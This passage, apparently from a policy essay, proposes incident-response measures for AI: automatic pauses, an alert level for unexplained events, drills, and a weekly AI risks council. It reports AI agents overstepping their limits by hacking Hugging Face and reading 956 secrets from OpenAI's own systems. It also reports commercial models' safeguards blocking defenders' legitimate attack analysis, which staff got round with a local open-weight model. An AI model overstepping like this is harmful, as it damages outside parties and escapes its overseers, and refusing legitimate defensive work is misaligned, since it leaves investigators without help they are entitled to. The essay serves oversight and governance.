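Such a rule could have helped on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems at 14:43, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. A pause one hour after the alarm would have come before the agents read the secrets. But staff connected the alarm to the hacking test only later, so the rule would also have had to specify what to pause when nobody knew the source. Pausing every hacking test in the affected environment would have been crude, but the company would have lost only some research time.

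Who can override a default action matters as much as the action itself. On 27 June, the on-call staff reviewed the evidence and advised against stopping. If they could have cancelled an automatic pause, they probably would have. Someone outside the team, who has seen earlier reports and can ask whether this is the second or third odd event in a month, should therefore decide whether to resume. For a government's default actions, the same reasoning favours giving that decision to an official who does not have to defend the original choice to leave a model running.

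### A level for "serious and unexplained"

Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a criterion but rejected it, partly because new events are not necessarily dangerous. They thought the pattern and near-miss criteria covered what mattered. But the pattern criterion only adds weight to incidents that resemble earlier ones, so an incident unlike any before it gets no extra attention for being new.

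A government could fix this with a temporary level for events that could plausibly do serious harm and that nobody can explain. The incident Hugging Face announced on 16 July would have qualified. The company said an autonomous agent had carried out thousands of actions, and it did not know which model the agent used or who controlled it.

When an event is new, the preset actions should aim to find out what is happening. That day, the AI office could have sent a description to every large developer and asked each to check whether its agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside company before Hugging Face's disclosure. It made the connection four days later. A 24-hour deadline for a reply might have saved three of those days, and OpenAI might also have stopped the agents before they read its secrets on 19 July.

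Officials could use such a level for any event that is awkward to classify, or leave it in force for months because nobody wants to say that the event has been explained. A 72-hour limit would help. When it expired, officials would have to move the event to an ordinary level, close it, or publish a reason for extending the investigation.

### Exercises with surprises

Officials can also test the alert levels in an exercise. Three teams could be given only what investigators knew about the Hugging Face incident on 27 June, then on 16 July, then on 21 July, and each team would choose a level at every stage. If one team chose 2 and another chose 4 from the same facts, the wording of the criteria would need revision. This would remove two weaknesses of the Arcadia test, since the raters would not have written the criteria and would not know how the incident ended.

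The organisers should then disable something the plan relies on. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. They now advise other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. A government whose plan relies on commercial models could use a drill to find out whether it would have the same problem.

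Organisers can only include surprises they can imagine, so no exercise will contain the event that actually happens. The aim of an exercise is to see how people behave when the plan does not fit. A useful measure would be the time between the first odd report and the first call to someone with the authority to act, even if the team never agrees on an alert level.

### A weekly council instead

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, would put more trust in judgment. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), she argues that the signs of a disaster are often visible beforehand, but nobody assembles them into a picture alarming enough to act on. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, one part of the US government had noticed suspicious students at flight schools, while another knew that two Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country.

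Easterly proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge, and concrete steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks none of this needs a new agency or law.

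The council's main advantage over a scale is that it could respond to an event that met no criterion. It could also have compared OpenAI's trouble with similar reports from other companies. It would have held about six weekly meetings between the first signs in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face.

But someone at OpenAI would have had to report those signs at the meeting, and the company's incident leaders did not know about them. Companies would take part in the council voluntarily unless Congress required them to share what they knew, and their representatives would be discussing evidence that could lead to restrictions on their own products. CNAS (2026), an American think tank that also called the break-in a warning shot, wants the government to obtain more information from developers and to expand CAISI's capacity to evaluate new risks. Both would give a council information beyond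 what companies chose to mention.

A weekly meeting is also too slow for an event already under way. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday and had finished there by Monday. The council could prepare for such events by keeping the list of those that always escalate and revising it as new ones came to light, but someone else would have to respond when one was reported.

The response would then depend on the one accountable official. Easterly's proposal gives that official the authority to act but has no provision for what happens if they hesitate. The council could set a date for each step it recommends, and the step would go ahead on that date unless the official canceled it in writing.
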